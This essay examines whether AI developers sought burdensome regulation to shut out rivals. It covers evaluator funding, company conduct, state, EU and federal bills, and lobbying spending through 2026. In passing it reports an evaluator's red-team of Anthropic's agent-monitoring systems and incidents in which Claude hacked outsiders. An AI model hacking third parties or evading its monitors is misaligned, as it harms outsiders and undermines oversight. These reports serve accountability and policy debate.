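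The payroll claim is false if taken literally. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. The indirect link is real but looks weaker than Bass suggests. METR's published list of supporters includes the fund that directs Tallinn's giving. It also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute, three supporters that would survive if Anthropic failed. The list doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, although it is incomplete. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", at a time when it was still open to donations from some AI company employees.

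Some of METR's work on Anthropic has been unflattering. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published that October, also revealed new vulnerabilities. This is some evidence of independence, though an evaluator that wanted to please a client could still publish criticisms the client would tolerate.

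Control over access and publication is probably a bigger threat than donations. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, CNA). The companies also choose their own reviewers. Under terms announced in October 2026, six METR employees work inside Anthropic. The company can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may object publicly when it does.

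Bass's description fits Accenture better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be preferable. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the work may still want the contract renewed.

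Some of the accusers, such as Sacks and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have financial interests of their own. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, says safety organisations "backed by Anthropic" have spent $6 billion on Democrats and left-wing causes. It is unclear who funds the Bull Moose Project or Bass. Knowing who funds them would not settle whether they are right, and the same is true of the safety groups.

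### Behaviour that could reveal a motive

A company's conduct can be better evidence of its motives than the identity of its investors. A developer that uses safety only as a pretext has little reason to back a rule that hurts it more than it helps, or to keep a position that has become unpopular. It also wouldn't want to exempt its rivals, and it wouldn't have held the same view before it had anything to sell. Anthropic's record on these points is the best documented, because in the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei and the company's critic Nathan Calvin each compiled a list of its conduct.

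Leaders of all five leading American developers took a view of AI risk before they had a model to sell. Sam Altman called for governments to regulate superhuman AI in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic's first funding round. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google later bought, named AI as the century's greatest risk in 2011. Elon Musk gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute years before he founded xAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposite view, calling talk of AI doomsday irresponsible in 2017. None of them invented an opinion to suit a product, but an old belief can still become convenient. In March 2023, for example, Musk signed an open letter asking every developer to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months, and in the same month he incorporated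 xAI, which needed time to catch up.

On cost, Anthropic has the strongest case. Amodei's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints, includes these examples:

- Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this used up much of a lead of several months.
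- Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries.

Anthropic also suffered for refusing to relax its limits on military use, which led to a contracting dispute with the US government and a court fight, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's choices hurt it substantially, but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

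These sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they also give Anthropic a commercial reason to want regulation. If its filters drive biologists to competitors, a law requiring every developer to install similar filters would bring some of them back.

Calvin lists several actions that count against Anthropic. The company rewrote its voluntary safety policy and dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. It also gave Congress a draft bill that would have preempted significant parts of state law. It blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Amodei defended the new safety policy as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better.

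The other companies can point to fewer choices that went against their own interests. Musk backed a California safety bill in 2024 that would have covered xAI, but in July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its competitors usually publish. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but only because the White House told it to. Google called for government-overseen audits of frontier models that same week, when the government was already holding models back, so the proposal took little courage. Meta has mostly opposed strict rules, which could reflect either sincere scepticism or a wish to protect its profits. Other steps don't distinguish the companies, because all five have published frontier safety policies and signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

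Keeping a position after it becomes unpopular is a harder test of sincerity, and most of the companies have changed theirs. Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023 but opposed government approval of new models in 2025, after Washington had turned against regulation. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has also stopped supporting export controls on chips. Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open release made AI safer, then wrote a year later that safety would require Meta to be careful about what it released openly. Anthropic kept asking for regulation while the White House was attacking it for doing so, though that position was unpopular mainly in Washington. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* considers the company sincere but observes that its stance helps it hire and keep the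 best researchers.

A developer's support for exempting rivals is the least useful evidence of its motive, because clear examples of a developer asking for an exemption that would help a close competitor are hard to find. Altman and Amodei have both said that rules should spare small companies, and the bill that Musk backed applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google and Meta have defended open-weight models, but they also publish such models themselves.

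The combined evidence makes pure pretext an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's conduct. The evidence on the other four is too thin or too mixed to show much about their motives.

### Whether investor pressure makes motive irrelevant

Some safety advocates think searching for motives is a waste of time. They argue that staying at the frontier takes billions of dollars, which only technology giants and a few large investors can supply. Those backers want a return and would not pay for a model that the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons, so a developer that put safety ahead of profit would lose its money and computing power to one that didn't. Whatever its leaders believe, the company that survives will oppose rules that cost it money or shape them to suit itself. They conclude that the public should treat its policy staff as lobbyists. OpenAI is the main example. When its board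 dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, its chief supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within a week.

Investors will tolerate more costly behaviour than this argument implies. Anthropic fought the government over military use and held back its best models for months, yet the stock market valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Wilcox. A defender of the argument could reply that caution paid for itself by attracting talented staff. But if whatever a successful company does counts as maximising profit, the argument can't be used to predict anything. Executives also seldom know which policy will earn the most, and when they have to guess, their beliefs can determine which one they choose.

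The argument is more convincing as a claim about the direction of commercial pressure. Dubach finds that growth increasingly puts Anthropic's safety mission in conflict with its revenue and its customers, and the company has already dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. Its new public shareholders may be less patient than its first investors, some of whom feared AI.

### Good faith and capture

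Capture can happen even when everyone involved is honest. A developer's staff may sincerely think their own testing methods are the best available, and legislators who know less about the subject may write those methods into law. If a cheaper method would work as well, and every competitor now has to rebuild its systems around the developer's methods, the company's influence has left the public worse off.

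Bad faith does not prove capture either. An executive who privately thinks AI risk is nonsense might support a useful accident-reporting law only to embarrass a careless competitor. A group can also profit from a law without capturing anyone, as the bootleggers did if the Baptists had enough votes to close the bars by themselves.

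## Which side developers took on proposed AI laws

Sacks's charge depends on developers having sought burdensome rules. Their letters and registered positions on particular bills show that, up to 2025, most large developers fought or tried to soften nearly every binding rule that legislators proposed. Anthropic was a partial exception. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began to ask for stricter rules, though Anthropic's draft bill was much milder than its chief executive's public proposal.

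### Altman's request for licences

The belief that AI companies want licences comes largely from the testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license the development of models above a certain capability level. The agency could withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. OpenAI openly advocated licensing at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

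A licence is the developer request that comes closest to what Stigler's theory predicts. But Congress never created the licensing agency, and OpenAI dropped the idea. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in Europe before Altman asked for stricter ones in Washington. In a paper for EU officials in September 2022, it argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a category that carried heavy duties under the proposed AI Act. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

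### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against these duties, mostly in private. Anthropic does not appear to have joined them.

Two much smaller European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, also lobbied and helped turn their governments against binding rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. The American leaders and their European challengers were therefore on the same side. The leaders would have had a reason to let the rules pass if they had expected them to cripple the challengers.

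The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept the duties in a narrower form. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, though the duties are lighter for many open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes how companies can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signature is weak evidence that a company wanted the rules, because the Act also binds companies that don't sign, and following the Code is the easiest way to show compliance.

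### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed the first American law with serious penalties for developers of dangerous models. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The original bill would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that broke the rules even if its model had harmed nobody.

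The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped to write the bill, and Musk endorsed it. Nearly everyone else in the industry was against it:

- OpenAI opposed the bill and said that the federal government should regulate AI instead.
- Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended".
- Meta registered "concerns" and said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.
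- Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress warned that its liability rules would stifle small companies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* adds that opponents also claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and urged a veto.

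Anthropic registered "support if amended" and asked for extensive changes. It mainly wanted the state not to enforce detailed rules before harm had occurred. Instead, developers would write their own safety plans, and a developer whose inadequate plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it.

Whatever its reasons, Anthropic used its influence to make the bill less demanding. Legislators made most of the changes it wanted, according to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. They removed the Frontier Model Division and limited civil penalties to cases where a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. They refused to make audits optional, narrow whistleblower protections or drop a rule requiring cloud providers to identify certain customers.

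Commentators have described Anthropic's final position as neutral, ambivalent or supportive. In its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom of 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill had improved so much that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Amodei, who signed the letter, also listed provisions that still worried the company. He never asked Newsom to sign the bill, so the letter is mildly favourable but not an endorsement.

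Amodei also told Newsom that the burden was probably feasible for "companies like ours" and that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. Those smaller companies would have struggled most to comply, so their exemption weakens the case for reading the first remark as proof that Anthropic expected to cope better than its rivals.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law based on the size and cost of models could miss dangerous smaller ones.

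### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which left out the liability rules. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The bill drew on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

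Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress registered as opponents, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce registered "opposed unless amended", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

OpenAI took a less direct approach in August 2025, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom without naming SB 53. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. By Lehane's account, OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to federal testing. His plan would have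 let OpenAI satisfy California's law without taking on any new duty to the state. He also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers, which is the opposite of what a company would want if it hoped to burden them with paperwork.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, before the legislature's final vote. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after it passed. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, complained that it put startups at a disadvantage. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The final law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. This exemption is far narrower than the one Lehane requested.

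New York's RAISE Act was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than it later became. It prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The trade groups that opposed it included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Tech:NYC, both of which have Amazon, Google and Meta as members. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised it, partly because he thought the fines could threaten smaller companies.

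Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and aligned most of the text with SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and gained an oversight office. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended law, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a super PAC that campaigned against Alex Bores, the law's author.

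A year later, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said that the company "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That was true by then, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 while it was still a bill. A company that endorses a law after it has passed may only be accepting what it can no longer prevent.

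### Attempts to override state laws

Several developers also supported federal preemption while arguing with individual states. OpenAI and Meta favoured it, as did CCIA and other trade groups. Google wanted it together with a light federal framework. Anthropic opposed it unless Congress first passed a strong federal standard.

The first big attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed that December.

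President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order itself cancels no state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

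The administration could still pressure states. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law that EPIC considers much weaker. Musk had supported SB 1047, so his position on AI laws depends heavily on the kind of rule.

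Industry lobbying had mixed results. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in 2026, but he signed it. The association reasonably argues that many different state laws are hard to follow. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

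A company that supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was asking for regulatory relief, whatever it hoped Congress would do later, because the moratorium didn't replace those laws with a strict national one. Supporting preemption alone doesn't prove that a company wants to escape regulation, since a preemption proposal could include such a law.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

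By June 2026 both companies had published plans for a federal law. The plans differed most on whether the government could stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main federal role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also proposed yearly independent audits, security requirements and incident reporting, and wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

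This plan would impose real costs but be a poor way to keep out competitors, because OpenAI ruled out refusals and long delays. It could still hurt some rivals, because federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Foreign developers and those that release open-weight models might find such an evaluation harder to obtain, though they would lose only government customers.

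Amodei went further eight days later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the United States should regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that presented unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

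The essay is the strongest evidence that a developer has sought burdensome rules. Small companies would have been exempt, but Anthropic's accompanying framework covered any developer of very large models that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a well-funded challenger even if it had no sales yet.

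Amodei explains the timing by saying that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. He says Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, and moved on to binding rules after its Mythos model showed how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks. The company's older statements support this. In the SB 1047 letter, Amodei wrote that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and his FAA proposal came 22 months later. Anthropic had a stronger market position by then, so the timing was also convenient, but the company did not invent the argument to justify the change.

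Anthropic's proposal shrank when the company turned it into a draft bill. Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026, and the procedure for stopping a model under it was slow and narrow:

1. Outside evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would examine its models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. The department could not block the model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.
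3. The judge could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
4. No other federal agency could suspend a model, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports.

Anthropic's draft bill let a developer release its model unless a judge said no, whereas an aviation-style system keeps an aircraft on the ground until the regulator approves it. The draft also overrode state laws such as SB 53. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. He noted that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the judge had to consider the harm from blocking a model but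 not the harm from leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than a bill already before the House.

Anthropic had its own reasons to fear unchecked executive power, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft bill left out some of what the company wanted, and that some members of Congress would not pass a bill unless it also limited regulation. He promised to revise the preemption language. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replied that circulating a bill shows what a company would settle for.

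In August, a month after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

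This request fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything else OpenAI had requested since 2023. The company was already paying for stronger safeguards, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extending such duties could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had another obvious motive, since it had just caused the kind of accident the change was meant to catch.

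In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including two on independent assessors and auditors, but all four had already passed the legislature. Lehane also wrote that federal safety rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". A company that mainly wanted to hold back cheap imitators would ask for rules that covered smaller developers and restricted open weights.

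### The federal bills of 2026

The House bill that Bullock preferred began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It combined safety duties for the largest developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on how companies develop AI models. Two large trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to the preemption. So did 203 state lawmakers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework so far, but thought it would be worse than nothing unless Congress fixed the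 preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, contains the rules on catastrophic risk. Developers would have to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the independent audits. It had never before backed a federal bill requiring outsiders to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

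A coalition of independent groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate in September for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Anthropic's October draft included independent evaluations, but not government standards or freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

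By December the bills in Congress had moved towards the coalition. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models and none of which would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
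- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would let the government set safety standards and limit how fast a developer's models improve, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

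The MONITOR Act resembles what Altman requested in 2023, but it conflicts with OpenAI's 2026 plan, under which CAISI could not approve or block anything. The SAFE AI Act would give the government more control than Amodei's June proposal and far more than Anthropic's October draft. None of the three is law, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes industry-friendly preemption less likely.

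### Whether developers sought burdensome rules

The table compares the companies' positions on the main proposals. A dash means the company's view is unclear from its letters, registered positions and public statements.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Lobbied to weaken | No known opposition | Lobbied to weaken | Lobbied to weaken | — |
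| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed safety chapter only |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Won amendments, then mildly favourable | Opposed unless amended | Registered concerns | Musk supported |
| SB 53, before passage | Lobbied against | Supported | — | — | — |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | — | Clark criticised it | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | — |
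| Preemption of state laws, 2025 | Supported | Opposed | Supported with a light federal framework | Supported | — |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Supports parts, including audits | Circulated a weaker draft | — | — | — |

This record could be read as refuting Sacks. The established companies had the most to gain from an entry barrier, yet most of them spent 2023 to 2025 resisting the rules that were supposed to create one. This argument is convincing for Meta and nearly as convincing for Google, which called for government-overseen audits in June 2026 but had long opposed binding rules.

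However, a developer could consistently oppose SB 1047 and still hope for licensing. Obsolete points out that a licensing system might favour established companies, but that no company wants more liability. OpenAI gave better evidence against a hidden wish for licensing when it turned against government approval in 2025 and left it out of its own plan in 2026.

Critics on the other side think developers praise regulation in general but fight or soften each binding rule. OpenAI fits this description well up to 2025. Altman asked for licences in Washington while the company lobbied against duties in Brussels. It then opposed one California safety bill and sought a way around the next. Anthropic fits in part, because it weakened SB 1047 and followed an ambitious essay with a modest draft bill.

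A company can honestly want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, so an objection alone doesn't prove hypocrisy. It helps to look at what the company proposes instead. In 2024 Anthropic proposed replacing penalties before a disaster with liability after one, which was weaker but would still have exposed it to large claims. Lehane's 2025 substitute would have added almost nothing to what OpenAI had already agreed to do. Anthropic's 2026 draft was weaker than a bill already in the House.

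The critics' description also leaves out two important cases in which a developer was not trying to soften a law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the industry's trade groups were fighting it, and OpenAI asked California to tighten a law that already applied to it. Sacks is therefore partly right about what Anthropic has wanted since 2025, and since August 2026 he could say much the same of OpenAI. The two companies have sought disclosure, testing, audits and monitoring, all of which cost money.

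In September, President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown by asking when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. AI developers haven't sought such regulation. Apart from Altman's abandoned licensing proposal, Amodei's request in June 2026 came closest to giving a regulator the power to shut out a rival, but his company's draft bill gave that power to a judge. California and New York had already passed their AI laws by then.

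## What filings, campaign money and studies show about influence

A company's position on a bill shows what it wanted from government. Lobbying reports, campaign donations and academic studies can show how hard it tried to get it and whom it reached. They seldom show whether a politician or official acted differently as a result, which is necessary to support a charge of capture.

### What an American lobbying report discloses

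A company that employs federal lobbyists must report every quarter how much it spent, which issues and bills it lobbied on, and which parts of government it contacted. For the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported contacting Congress, the White House, the Small Business Administration and the Departments of Commerce and State. The issues it listed included copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, AI safety oversight and antitrust protection for information sharing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

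The company doesn't have to state in the filing which side it took. In the same quarter Anthropic listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data-centre developers pay for the electricity that data centres use. The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the bill passed, amended or killed. Filings don't show results either. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, a declared expense doesn't mean that a company received favourable treatment.

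Much of what companies do to influence policy never appears in these reports. The reports list institutions such as the House or the Commerce Department, but not the people in the meetings. State lobbying, including developers' fights over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, is mostly recorded in separate state registers. Most public relations is missing too. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, one expert mentioned a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about good uses of AI. Another had attended dinners where hosts stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition".

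Companies can also choose between two definitions of lobbying. The news site Infobae reports that Nvidia used the tax code's definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the lobbying law's. The tax definition includes some state lobbying and some appeals to the public, so Nvidia's totals are not strictly comparable with those of the other two companies.

### Spending from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic spent very little on lobbying at first. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The website Ithildin lists OpenAI's lobbying reports, which start with $260,000 for the last quarter of 2023 and total $1.76 million for 2024. OpenAI's 2025 total was $2.99 million, including the $890,000 that Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026)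 gives for the last quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all set company records for lobbying spending.

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The older figures for the large technology companies come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The early 2026 figures come from the watchdog group Issue One, as published by the campaign group Tech Oversight, and the second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

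| Company | Q3 2023 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 | — | — |
| Google (Alphabet in 2026) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | — | — |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | — | — |
| Nvidia | — | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | — | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Google and Microsoft each spent as much on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 as in any quarter since 2020, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry and almost nine times as much as OpenAI, while Alphabet spent $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

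These totals cover all of a company's lobbying. Meta and Google lobby on many issues besides AI, including privacy, encryption and children's safety online, while nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying relates to AI. On AI policy alone, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably closer to Meta and Google than the table shows.

Press reports often give higher totals than these. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 at $7.5 million, although the three companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the two definitions of lobbying. Different definitions make companies' figures hard to compare, but they don't explain why the total is larger than the sum of its parts. Double counting is a more likely reason. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include the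 fees it pays to outside firms, and those firms also file reports, so adding the two counts the same fees twice. Ithildin gives a total of $6.95 million for OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 by adding the amounts for three outside firms to the company's own $5.01 million. The Revolving Door Project, another watchdog, uses the lower figure. Double counting probably also explains why Infobae reports that Nvidia spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026, when the quarterly figures in the table add up to $4.7 million.

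The number of lobbyists has grown along with the money. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One counted 324 in the next quarter, including 30 from outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 26% of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at some point in 2025, up from 11% in 2020.

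Many of them had clients outside the AI industry. Organisations that listed AI in their filings in 2023 included Coca-Cola, the main American sports leagues and AARP, which represents older Americans and was worried about age discrimination in hiring software. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Some of that money came from the industry's opponents. The same article reports that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid more to registered lobbyists than Anthropic or Apple did. AI developers therefore face an organised industry with its own money on copyright, but mostly nonprofits on catastrophic risk.

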